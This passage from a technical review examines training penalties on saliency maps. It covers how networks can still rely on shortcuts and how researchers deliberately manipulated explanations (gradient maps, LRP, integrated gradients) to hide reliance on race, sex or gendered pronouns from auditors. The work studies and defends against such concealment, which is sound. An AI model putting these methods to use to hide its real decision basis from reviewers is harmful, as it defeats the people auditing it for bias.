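But some of their other results suggest that the networks used the feature less, or at least differently. LIME and integrated gradients both examine inputs some distance from the original record, so their scores would also fall if the networks relied on the feature less. The partial dependence plots, which show the average output across all records as a feature is set to each of its values in turn, sometimes changed a lot after retraining. A partial reduction in reliance would fit all of these results, although the paper doesn't report how often switching the feature changed an individual prediction.

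Modifying the networks had no consistent effect on six standard fairness measures either, including the differences between groups in accuracy and in the rate of favourable predictions. Across ten combinations of data set and feature, the modified networks were sometimes fairer, sometimes less fair and sometimes about the same, although the sensitive feature had become unimportant on the map in every case.

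*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 variants of saliency methods in hate speech detection and found a similar limit. Saliency scores on words for race, gender and religion helped to find individual biased predictions and, when used in training, to reduce bias, but they were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

### When the predictions stay the same by construction

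In the experiments so far, the loss did not tie the new network's outputs to the old one's. Dimanov and colleagues list keeping the outputs similar as a goal, but their loss contains only the labels and the gradient penalty. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, tied the outputs together explicitly for text classifiers by leaving the original network unchanged and adding the output of a second, small network to its output. They trained the second network to favour no class, so that it would hardly affect the prediction, but to have large gradients on words they chose.

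Adding a function like $0.01\sin(1000x)$, which is steep but hardly varies, changes a model's slopes a lot and its outputs very little. For reliance we can be more exact. If $f$ is the original class score and $g$ is the added one, the triangle inequality gives

$$\left| R_S(f+g) - R_S(f) \right| \le R_S(g)$$

If replacing feature $S$ hardly changes $g$, then adding $g$ to a classifier hardly changes the classifier's reliance on $S$, even if $g$ has steep slopes. The combined classifier gave the same prediction as the original on 99% of examples in a sentiment task and 98% in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. This is a much clearer case of concealment than the income example, because the combined classifier still contains the original network, which produces the decisions.

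In the gradient maps, the first word of the sentence had the highest score in 8.3% of cases for the original sentiment classifier and 99.5% for the combined one. With integrated gradients, the figure rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, because the rapid ups and downs of the second network largely cancel along the path. But it rose to 47.8% when Wang and colleagues also retrained the original sentiment network to have small gradients.

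They then tried to hide a known bias. They trained a classifier to distinguish surgeons' biographies from physicians', after removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data. On the gradient map, pronouns such as "he" and "her" scored 15% above the average word before the second network was added and 56% below it afterward. On the integrated gradients map, their scores rose from 43% to 54% above average, so anyone using that method would still have seen the bias.

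Wang and colleagues had also tried penalizing the gradients of a whole language model directly, as Heo and Dimanov did with other kinds of network. In preliminary experiments this noticeably lowered accuracy.

### Training for cleaner maps

Some researchers penalize a network in order to get a better map, without any view about which features it should use. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted to remove the speckled noise from gradient maps. At each training step, their method finds the input values with the lowest gradients, replaces them, and runs the network again on the altered input $\tilde x$. The loss is

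$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two sets of class probabilities are. Nobody supplies a mask or a target map.

This loss doesn't quite fit the general form, because it measures the distance between two outputs, not between an explanation and a target. The explanation only determines which values to replace, so the penalty acts on the network's behaviour. If a feature looks unimportant on the map but replacing it changes the output, the loss goes up, and training reduces the network's reliance on that feature. The map becomes more accurate partly because the network changes to match it.

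The measured gains were often modest. On film reviews, removing the words that the gradient map ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. On a fact-checking data set, the figures were 0.008 and 0.007. Time series results for transformer networks mostly did not improve. Training an image classifier took a little over three times as long.

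A cleaner map of this kind does not protect against shortcuts. In Decoy MNIST, a network that relies on the grey patch has large gradients there, so the method would keep the patch and might replace parts of the digit. Training would then push the network to give the same answer without those parts. The map could end up sharp and accurately show that the network uses only the patch.

### Does the loss reveal the developer's intent?

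The table compares the losses by the features visible in the training code and adds the researchers' stated purpose.

| Work | Starting point | Target | Old outputs explicitly preserved? | Explanation used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | New network | Zero inside the mask | No | Input gradient | Correct |
| Rieger and colleagues, skin photographs | Network trained on other photographs | Zero for the coloured patch | No | Contextual decomposition | Correct |
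| Liu and Avci | New or already trained network | Zero for identity words | No | Integrated gradients | Correct |
| Heo and colleagues, income | Already trained | Zero for race and sex | No | LRP | Conceal |
| Heo and colleagues, location fooling | Already trained | High at the picture's edge, zero in the middle | No | LRP or Grad-CAM | Conceal |
| Dimanov and colleagues | Already trained | Zero for one column | No | Gradient of the task loss | Conceal |
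| Wang and colleagues | Trained network plus a small added one | High on chosen words | Yes, by construction | Gradient times input | Conceal |
| Ismail and colleagues | New network | None | No | Gradient, to choose what to replace | Cleaner maps |

Most of the columns don't separate correction from concealment. A penalty added after initial training isn't a sign of concealment, since Liu and Avci used one to correct a network they had already trained. A zero target on a sensitive feature isn't one either, since Rieger and colleagues assigned zero importance to gendered words to make a text classifier ignore them. They write that what counts as a right reason depends entirely on the practitioner. Wang and colleagues describe the technique used by Rieger's and Liu's teams as similar to the one used to manipulate explanations, and distinguish the two by their goals.

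A penalty computed from the old network's map does not always produce a misleading saliency map. Heo and colleagues penalized the pixels that scored highest on the original map. Ross and colleagues do nearly the same thing in their find-another-explanation procedure, which they use to discover what other rules a data set contains, but they train a new network each time.

Two details are more informative. The first is a target that no expert could want, such as high scores on the frame of every photograph or on the first word of every sentence. But a developer who wants to hide something doesn't need such a target, because a target of zero on the sensitive feature is enough and looks legitimate.

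The other is a term that keeps the old outputs. Whether this term is compatible with correcting the network depends on the examples it is applied to. On the Decoy MNIST training images, a network that relies on the digit and one that relies on the patch give the same answers, so a developer could preserve those answers and still correct the network. On images with random patches, the two networks disagree. Preserving a patch-reliant network's answers there would preserve its reliance on the patch, which a developer trying to correct it would have no reason to do. Even without such a term, a network may keep its old behaviour because training started from that behaviour and the task loss does little to change it.

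A penalty can produce a misleading saliency map even when it is used in good faith. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) used the two-term loss in good faith on pictures of clothing with planted shortcuts. Penalties on saliency maps raised the share of importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the label.

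## How can a model satisfy the penalty and still rely on the shortcut?

A gradient penalty adds up the slopes of a model's output at the training examples, whereas reliance is how much the output changes when a feature changes. A model can make these slopes small in four ways and still use the shortcut's information. It can add the same function to all its class scores, flatten its output only at the training examples, change its slopes in directions along which real data never vary, or move the weight to another feature. A developer could do any of these on purpose, but most can also happen by accident because they often reduce accuracy less than giving up the shortcut would.

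### Adding the same function to every class score

A network with several classes computes one logit per class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

Take a shortcut $s$ and two classes with logits $(s, -s)$. The probability of the first class is

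$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{-s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2s}} = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-2s}}$$

The last expression is the softmax of the logits $(0, -2s)$, which we get by subtracting $s$ from both original logits. The two models give the same probabilities for every value of $s$ (for example, the first class gets 0.881 at $s = 1$ and 0.119 at $s = -1$), so they rely on the shortcut equally. But the slope of the first logit is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, so a saliency map made from that logit would give the shortcut no importance in the second model.

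Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show more generally that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits adds $\nabla g$ to each logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss unchanged. The gradient of a single logit can therefore look like anything. This matters in practice because saliency maps are usually computed from a single logit, as Anders and colleagues' are.

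In the model with logits $(0, -2s)$, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also return 0 for the first logit, even though they average gradients over many points, because that logit is 0 everywhere. An intervention test that measured only that logit would also show no effect, so the outputs in $R_S$ have to be probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly say that tests that delete pixels should measure the change in probability or accuracy.

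The dependence on $s$ has moved to the second logit, whose slope went from $-1$ to $-2$. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) describes a related limitation of gradient penalties, which reduce reliance on unwanted features of one class but not those of the other classes. A developer could also hide the second logit's slope by subtracting the largest logit from every logit. The predicted class's logit would then always be 0, and its slope would be 0 except where classes tie for the largest logit.

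This can happen without any intent to deceive if the penalty covers only one logit. Let the logits be $w_1 s$ and $w_2 s$, with $w_1 - w_2 = 2$ to keep the probabilities fixed. Weight decay favours the even split $(1, -1)$, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $0^2 + 2^2$. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the first slope and weight decay of strength $\mu$, the total $\lambda w_1^2 + \mu(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is smallest at

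$$w_1 = \frac{2\mu}{\lambda + 2\mu}$$

With the 2017 settings, $\lambda = 1000$ and $\mu = 0.0001$, this gives $w_1 \approx 0.0000002$. The penalty is then almost zero, and the model's decisions are exactly the same as before.

Penalizing the gradients of log probabilities prevents this workaround, because adding the same term to both outputs doesn't change the probabilities. At $s = 1$, the summed log probabilities have a slope of $-1.52$ in both models, so the 2017 penalty is 2.32 in both. GradMask also prevents it by penalizing the gradient of the difference between the two outputs, where the common term cancels.

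If the gradient of a logit can look like anything, it is odd that the maps of ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as an unintended model of what each class looks like, so the gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class. They tested the idea on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks whose implicit models of the data were better or worse than an ordinary network's. They then used each network's gradients to choose unimportant pixels, replaced those pixels, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy on the altered images.

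Gradients from the network with the better-looking saliency map, and from a network trained with a general gradient penalty, identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A sensible-looking map may therefore owe much of its appearance to the data and be less informative about the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients where they can.

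### Flat at the examples, steep between them

A penalty on log probabilities still measures slopes only at the training examples. Suppose the shortcut takes two values, $s = 1$ if an X-ray has a hospital tag and $s = -1$ if it doesn't. Compare a model whose output is $s$ with one whose output is

$$f(s) = \frac{3s - s^3}{2}$$

The two models give the same output on every X-ray, since $f(1) = 1$ and $f(-1) = -1$. But the slope of $f$ is $3(1 - s^2)/2$, which is 0 at both values and 1.5 at $s = 0$, where there are no X-rays. Switching the tag changes the output by 2 in both models, even though the squared slope on every example is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Using log probabilities makes no difference here, because if $f$ is the logit, the slope of the summed log probabilities is $(1 - 2p)f'(s)$, which is also 0 on every X-ray.

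A ReLU network can do the same with two neurons:

$$f(s) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(s + \tfrac12) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s - \tfrac12) - 1$$

This function is $-1$ up to $s = -\tfrac12$, rises to 1 at $s = \tfrac12$, and stays there. At $s = 1$ both neurons are active, and their slopes of 2 and $-2$ cancel to give a slope of zero. The derivative of the squared penalty with respect to each weight is also zero, so the penalty doesn't change a network that already has this shape. The squares of the four weights sum to 10, so weight decay with a coefficient of 0.0001 adds only 0.001 to the loss.

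With more steps, the trick works for shortcuts that take more values. Pixels in a stored image usually have whole-number brightness values from 0 to 255. The function

$$f(s) = s - \frac{\sin(2\pi s)}{2\pi}$$

equals $s$ at every whole number, and its slope, $1 - \cos(2\pi s)$, is 0 there. A model of this form would have a penalty of zero on every image that anyone could store in the usual format, even though its output followed the brightness of the pixel exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the gradient of the loss is unreliable as well, by adding a fast, shallow wave to the loss, like the earlier $0.01\sin(1000x)$.

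Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce 255 separate steps by chance. A hospital tag needs only one.

Smoothness limits how far the trick can go. Suppose the slope of a function changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, and is zero at two points a distance $\delta$ apart. Between them, the slope can rise to at most $\kappa\delta/2$ at the midpoint before it has to come down again, so the two outputs differ by at most

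$$\frac{\kappa\delta^2}{4}$$

For the hospital tag, $\delta = 2$, so the limit is $\kappa$. The cubic reaches a difference of 2 because its slope changes at a rate of up to 3. If we forced $\kappa$ down to 0.2 and the slopes at the X-rays were zero, switching the tag could move the output by at most 0.2.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion for a different kind of model. They consider a function of two inputs, $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$, and fit it with a Gaussian process, a method that starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the data. They require the slope with respect to the shortcut to be exactly zero at every training point. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on how much the output changes when the shortcut changes by $\delta$:

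$$f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\right)$$

Here $\Theta$ means "of the order of", and $\alpha/\beta$ is the expected value of $1/\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can vary. The bound is small only when $\alpha/\beta$ is small, which means choosing very smooth functions.

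In the proof, Heo, Piratla and colleagues treat the $N$ zero slopes as $N$ extra observations, which they can do because differentiation is linear. This lets them write the fitted function in closed form and compare its values at $x_2$ and $x_2 + \delta$.

The theorem supports the claim that zero slopes at the training points don't prevent a model from depending on the shortcut, and that smoothness limits this dependence. It doesn't show that every model with zero slopes depends on the shortcut, because the $\Theta$ omits constants that depend on the training labels. If all the labels were 0, the fitted function would be 0 everywhere and the shortcut would have no effect. The proof also assumes that the point in question is much further than $\delta$ from every training example. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Heo, Piratla and colleagues derive a limit proportional to the sum of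 the squared weights times the distance moved. That limit also comes from the size of the weights, which weight decay controls.

A small network trained on points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate is the shortcut, illustrates this. A network that ignores the shortcut would have vertical decision boundaries. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical near every training point but curved overall, so moving a point straight up or down could still change its class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

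A network can satisfy the penalty and still rely on the shortcut without anyone designing it to conceal anything. Weight decay can remedy this, but developers generally can't apply it to the shortcut alone, so it smooths the whole network, including its response to the core feature.

A model trained with the penalty doesn't always keep relying on the shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, the 2017 penalty restored the lost accuracy with very light weight decay. This may be because the grey patch has ten shades, so a network that used the patch and still satisfied the penalty would need an output that is flat around each shade, which is harder to learn than a single step.

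### Directions in which real data never vary

Most possible images look like static. Photographs and scans occupy a tiny part of the space of all inputs, and researchers often assume that this part is a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, called the data manifold. At any point on the manifold, some directions run along the surface towards other realistic images, and the rest lead off it. Training examples determine the model's output on the manifold, but not the slope of that output in the directions that lead off it.

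Anders and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold $S$ in a $D$-dimensional input space, with $d$ much smaller than $D$, and that a classifier $g$ has bounded slopes. Then for any target map $h$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ such that, for every $x$ on $S$,

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial \tilde g}{\partial x_i}(x) - h_i(x)\right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

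The two classifiers have the same loss on all data from the manifold, and the second classifier's gradient map is close to whatever target we chose. The bound on the difference between the map and the target assumes that we first rescale the maps so that their entries lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Anders and colleagues treat MNIST digits as roughly 30-dimensional, which makes the bound $30/784$, or about 0.04. They prove the same result for gradient times input and for one version of LRP.

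The proof has four steps:

1. Around each point of the manifold, choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along the surface and the others lead off it. The others are all zero on the surface itself.
2. Define a new function as $g$ plus the sum of $h_i x_i$ over the coordinates that lead off. On the surface the added terms are zero, so the output is unchanged, but the slope in each of those directions is now $h_i$.
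3. Join the local functions using smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. Because their sum is constant, the weights leave the slopes on the surface as they were.
4. Count the errors. The slopes match the target exactly in $D - d$ directions. In the other $d$, the squared error is at most 1 each, so the average is at most $d/D$.

The last step also shows a limit of the theorem, which is that slopes along the manifold can't change while the outputs on real data stay the same. Suppose the data contained the same digit with many different shades of grey patch. All 16 pixels of a patch have the same shade, so the outputs would determine the sum of their slopes. A network that used only one pixel to detect the shade could spread that pixel's slope evenly over all 16, which would reduce the sum of the squared slopes to a sixteenth. Any further reduction would require the network to respond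 less to the patch.

The Decoy MNIST training images, however, have one shade for each digit, so no 3 has a slightly brighter patch than the other 3s. Brightening a patch therefore moves an image off the manifold of the training data, and the slope of the model's output in that direction can be zero. The test images have random shades, so they are off the manifold too, and models with equal loss on the manifold can have different losses on them.

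### The credit example

Anders and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bank that decides on loans using gender (1 for men and $-1$ for women) and income. Its logistic regression has a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third column, taxes, which is always 0.4 times income. For every applicant,

$$0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0$$

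so the bank can add any multiple of the left-hand side to the score without changing a decision. Adding 1000 times the left-hand side gives the weights $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$. For an applicant with a scaled income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, income and taxes contributed 0.05 to the original score. In the new model they contribute $200.05 - 200$, which is also 0.05.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Gender's share |
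|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | 0.06% |
| Original, projected onto the data | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 88% |
| Manipulated, projected onto the data | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 88% |

Gender's share of the total gradient falls from 90% to 0.06%, so it almost disappears from a normalized map. Its absolute gradient is still 0.9, and switching an applicant's gender still changes the score by 1.8, so a penalty on the absolute gradient, like the one from 2017, would not have fallen. The example hides gender only from people who compare features with each other, as most people do when they look at a heatmap.

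The new map is accurate in one sense. Raising an applicant's income by 0.01 without changing their taxes would raise the score by 4, but such an applicant can't exist under a fixed tax rate. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. A real tax column wouldn't be an exact multiple of income, and with a weight of $-1000$, an error of 0.002 in recorded taxes would affect the score more than the applicant's gender does.

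### The image experiments and the projection remedy

Nobody can write down a manipulated neural network directly, so Anders and colleagues trained one. Their loss contains the squared difference between the original and manipulated models' outputs, plus the squared difference between the manipulated model's saliency map and a target picture of the number 42. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes).

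The manipulated networks' maps showed the target, a 42, whatever the input was. Their structural similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Anders and colleagues put the change in accuracy at about 0.2%, which is a fair summary for MNIST and FashionMNIST, but the CIFAR10 networks lost between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points.

Their remedy is to project the gradient onto the manifold, keeping only the part that runs along it. Two classifiers that agree on the manifold have the same slopes along it, so their projected maps are identical. In the credit example, projection removes the component along $(0, 0.4, -1)$, which points off the manifold, so both models have the same map.

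Doing this for images requires estimating the manifold. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. For CIFAR10, where images lack close enough neighbours, they trained autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct images) and derived the directions from those. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they expect the process to be difficult and require a lot of computation for larger collections such as ImageNet.

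After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar. Anders and colleagues had much less success when they trained networks to manipulate the projected maps directly.

Projection can also hide a shortcut. Gender in the credit example takes only two values, so the applicants lie on two separate lines, one for each gender. Anders and colleagues treat the data as a plane that contains both lines, so gender keeps its value of 0.9. But if we estimated the surface from an applicant's nearest neighbours and they all had the same gender, gender would count as a direction that leads off the data. Projection would then remove gender even from the map of the original, openly discriminatory model.

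### Off-manifold slopes in ordinary training

A model's gradients can point off the data manifold without anyone intending it, whereas a map that shows a 42 on every picture has to be made deliberately. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) prove that a classifier can make no errors on test data even though its gradient lies along the manifold for almost half of the examples and at right angles to it for almost all the rest. Ordinary training can produce their classifier, and a small simulated network behaved the same way.

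They also measured how much of the gradient lies along the manifold. To know the manifold exactly, they generated digits from a network with 10 adjustable numbers, so the images formed a 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels. The score was the length of the gradient's projection onto that surface divided by the length of the whole gradient. A random direction would score about 0.1. An ordinary classifier averaged 0.31, and one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs averaged 0.68. In ordinary training, the score rose quickly at first, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

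The penalty squares the slopes, and $0.31^2$ is about 0.1, so roughly nine-tenths of the squared gradient came from directions in which the digits never vary. If the gradient inside a mask is similar, even a penalty used in good faith could fall by about 90% before the network had to respond any differently to realistic changes. Training would probably reduce the gradient in those unused directions first, because doing so has no effect on the cross-entropy.

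Removing these slopes has some value. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) shows that a model whose gradients lie along the manifold doesn't react to changes leading off it, which makes it more stable. But the shortcut that worries a hospital varies among real X-rays, so removing these slopes need not remove it. Bordt and colleagues caution that alignment with the manifold isn't enough for a good explanation, since a random direction along the manifold would be perfectly aligned and have nothing to do with the model.

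### Moving the weight to another feature

In the credit example, the bank used a column that duplicated income. Suppose it had a column that duplicated gender instead, such as the applicant's title, coded 1 for Mr and $-1$ for Ms. Gender minus title is then zero for every applicant, so subtracting 0.9 times this difference from the model's score moves the whole weight from gender to title without changing any decision.

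This time, the absolute gradient for gender is zero everywhere, for every version of the penalty. The map is also correct. The model no longer relies on the gender column, so switching it while leaving the title alone changes nothing. But the bank discriminates against women exactly as before. The mask is at fault because it covers only one of two columns that carry the same information.

Proxies need no intent, and training moves the weight to them by itself. Let the weights on gender and title be $w_1$ and $w_2$, which must add up to 0.9 to keep the decisions. Weight decay alone splits them evenly, 0.45 each. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ on gender changes the best value to

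$$w_1 = \frac{0.9\mu}{\lambda + 2\mu}$$

which is practically zero at the 2017 settings, leaving 0.9 on title. The cross-entropy is the same throughout, so nothing in the training loss favours dropping the information.

Images contain many such proxies. If an annotator's mask covered 15 of the 16 pixels in a grey patch, the remaining pixel would still reveal the digit.

An imperfect copy of a feature can still act as a proxy for it. In *RKHS-SHAP*, Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021) generated 3,000 records with five features, the last two of which had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. They treated the fifth feature as sensitive and penalized its Shapley value, the score that SHAP computes. As they strengthened the penalty, the fifth feature's contribution shrank towards zero, but the fourth feature kept contributing.

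In a linear model that can't use the fifth feature, the best weight on the fourth rises from 4 to $4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 13$. This model still explains about 91% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 7% for a model without either feature.

Chau and colleagues also tried a version of the Shapley value that accounts for correlations. It fills in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones, so a feature gets credit for what it reveals about the others. When they penalized this version, the fourth feature's contribution shrank as well. They recommend it for fairness, where the aim is to remove the information, not just the column.

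### Several shortcuts at once

Data sets often contain several shortcuts that aren't copies of each other. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested methods for removing shortcuts on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a data set in which both the background and a second object in the picture predict the type of car. They found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that the model may switch to a shortcut nobody has identified.

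With a correlated proxy, the weight moves from one feature to the other. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that removing a shortcut can do harm even if no weight moves. Alavi analyses a linear classifier in which each feature agrees with the label with some probability, independently of the others. If a feature agrees with probability $\rho$, the best classifier gives it a weight of $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. This weight doesn't depend on the other features, so removing one shortcut leaves the weights of the others unchanged.

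Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background 80% and the second object 95%. Their votes have strengths of 2.20, 1.39 and 2.94. When only the second object is misleading, the votes for the right answer total $2.20 + 1.39$ and the vote against it is 2.94, so the classifier is right by a margin of 0.64. If a penalty removes the background's vote, the margin becomes $2.20 - 2.94 = -0.75$, and the classifier gets all of these pictures wrong. The classifier relies on the second object no more than before, but the background no longer helps the core feature outweigh it.

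A developer who measured accuracy only on these pictures would conclude that the penalty had backfired, but the margin improved from $-2.13$ to $-0.75$ in the group where both shortcuts mislead. Alavi proves that removing another shortcut in this model never lowers worst-group accuracy, although particular groups can get worse, and reports the same pattern in deep networks trained on images with several shortcuts.

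The developer doesn't have to remove every shortcut, provided the core feature outweighs all those that remain. In this example, removing only the second object would have been enough, because the core feature's 2.20 would then exceed the background's 1.39 in every group.

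## When the penalty is used in good faith, does reliance fall?

The 2017 penalty worked on Decoy MNIST, where the network was small and the shortcut was a grey patch. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested the penalty and several alternatives on a larger network and real X-rays. For each trained network, they measured how well the saliency map matched an expert's outline and how well the network performed on data where the shortcut misleads. They initially assumed that the two would improve together.

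### Crosses and chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, on three tasks. Each task has a shortcut that predicts the label in the training data but usually or always indicates the wrong label in the test data.

In the synthetic task, each image contains one or two crosses, and the network has to predict how many. Every training image also contains a small box, in the bottom left corner if there is one cross and in the bottom right if there are two. In the test images, the corners are swapped.

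The other two tasks use chest X-rays. In one, the network predicts an enlarged heart and the shortcut is the site that took the X-ray. In the other, it predicts pneumonia and the shortcut is the view, meaning whether the beam passed through the patient front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test, 90% came from the other.

They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. If healthy patients have the opposite skew, a network that used only the view would get 0.90 on data like the training set and 0.10 on the test set. A test AUC far below 0.5 therefore suggests that the network relies on the shortcut.

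They scored each map by its intersection over union (IoU) with the expert's outline. They took the map's highest-scoring pixels, as many as the outline contains, and divided the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. Since the two sets are the same size, an IoU of 0.22 means that about 36% of the top pixels lie inside the outline.

They compared six ways of training, with ten runs each:

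- ordinary training
- the 2017 gradient penalty, applied outside the outline
- GradMask, applied to the same region
- ActDiff, which compares the network's internal activations for an image and for a copy with the pixels outside the outline shuffled, and penalizes the distance between them
- an adversarial method, in which a second network tries to tell those two sets of activations apart and the classifier learns to prevent it
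- training on the shuffled copies alone, followed by testing on whole images

On the synthetic images, the ordinary network quickly learned to use the box, and its AUC on the reversed images fell to 0. The two gradient penalties prevented this, although training was unstable and performance never reached the best possible level. The penalized networks' saliency maps also moved away from the box. Across all runs, networks with more overlap tended to have a higher AUC.

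But the network trained on shuffled copies was an exception. It learned to count crosses, yet its map still highlighted the box. Its training images never contained an intact box, so nothing in training rewarded using one or kept the gradients there small.

### Where the map and the accuracy disagree

On the X-rays, the relationship between overlap and AUC disappeared. These are the results for the pneumonia task:

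| Training | Test AUC, view reversed | Overlap (IoU), view reversed | Test AUC, no view correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Across the six rows, the correlation between AUC and overlap in the reversed test is about −0.07. GradMask had the best map, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Training on shuffled copies gave the worst map and an AUC 0.07 higher than GradMask's, but that difference could be chance because the AUC for shuffled copies varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.16). Both methods improved AUC over ordinary training by much more than 0.07, GradMask with more overlap and shuffled copies with less.

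Viviano and colleagues stress that GradMask did not beat random guessing. The rise in AUC from 0.20 to 0.49 is still encouraging on reliance, because a network that ranked patients by the view would score far below 0.5. But an AUC near 0.5 has several possible causes. The network may have given similar weight to the view and the lungs, which conflict in this test, or it may have learned very little about either. Switching the view while keeping the patient the same would show which explanation is right, but nobody can do that to an existing X-ray.

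On the site task, too, AUC and the overlap did not always improve together. Training on shuffled copies improved AUC but not the overlap. When the training data had no site correlation, GradMask improved the overlap, but its AUC was only 0.01 higher than that of ordinary training (0.94 versus 0.93).

The 2017 penalty can also change behaviour without changing the map much. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports results for two medical image data sets with planted artifacts and exact masks. The penalty raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.51 on one biased test set and from 0.62 to 0.82 on the other. The artifact's share of relevance on the map fell only from 0.55 to 0.53 and from 0.51 to 0.45. A developer who looked only at these maps would have concluded that the penalty had failed.

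In the pneumonia table, by contrast, the 2017 penalty changed neither the map nor the AUC, probably because it was applied so weakly. Viviano and colleagues set the strength of each penalty by an automatic search between 0.0001 and 10, which gave 0.0001 for the 2017 penalty on both X-ray tasks. Ross and colleagues had typically used 1000. Gradients differ in size between networks, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the 0.21 is weak evidence about what the penalty does at a useful strength.

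### Did the masks cover the wrong thing?

In the synthetic images, the shortcut is a box in a corner that a mask can cover completely, but the view of an X-ray affects the whole image. Viviano and colleagues found that the lungs, shoulders and torso all looked different on average between the two classes once the view was correlated with the label. A network that looks only at the lungs can therefore still detect the view. GradMask could have moved the saliency map onto the lungs and left much of the shortcut available to the network.

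A defender of gradient penalties could reply that GradMask worked as intended and the masks were at fault. Viviano and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that the cause of poor generalization may not always have a location in the image. The reply is a good defence of the penalty, but it makes the map less useful for checking a model, because the developer would see the highlights move to the lungs and could not tell from the map that the model still relied on the view.

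ActDiff used the same outlines and reached 0.68, which suggests that the masks were not the whole problem. But a result in an appendix makes it unclear how much the outlines contributed to that score. When the search could choose much smaller penalty strengths, it picked about one trillionth, and the AUC was 0.71. Viviano and colleagues suspect that ActDiff is powerful even at tiny strengths. The learning rate might be a simpler explanation, since it was 0.000017 in that run and about 0.01 for the ordinary network.

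The site task provides better evidence that the masks were not the whole problem. In an additional experiment with five runs per method, training on copies with the pixels outside the outline shuffled raised the test AUC from 0.64 to 0.78, which suggests that the outlines did separate out much of the shortcut. With the same outlines and a strength of 1, GradMask reached 0.74, but the 2017 penalty reached only 0.59. Badly placed masks could therefore plausibly explain the pneumonia results, but they don't explain why the 2017 penalty failed on the site task.

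### When other features carry the same information

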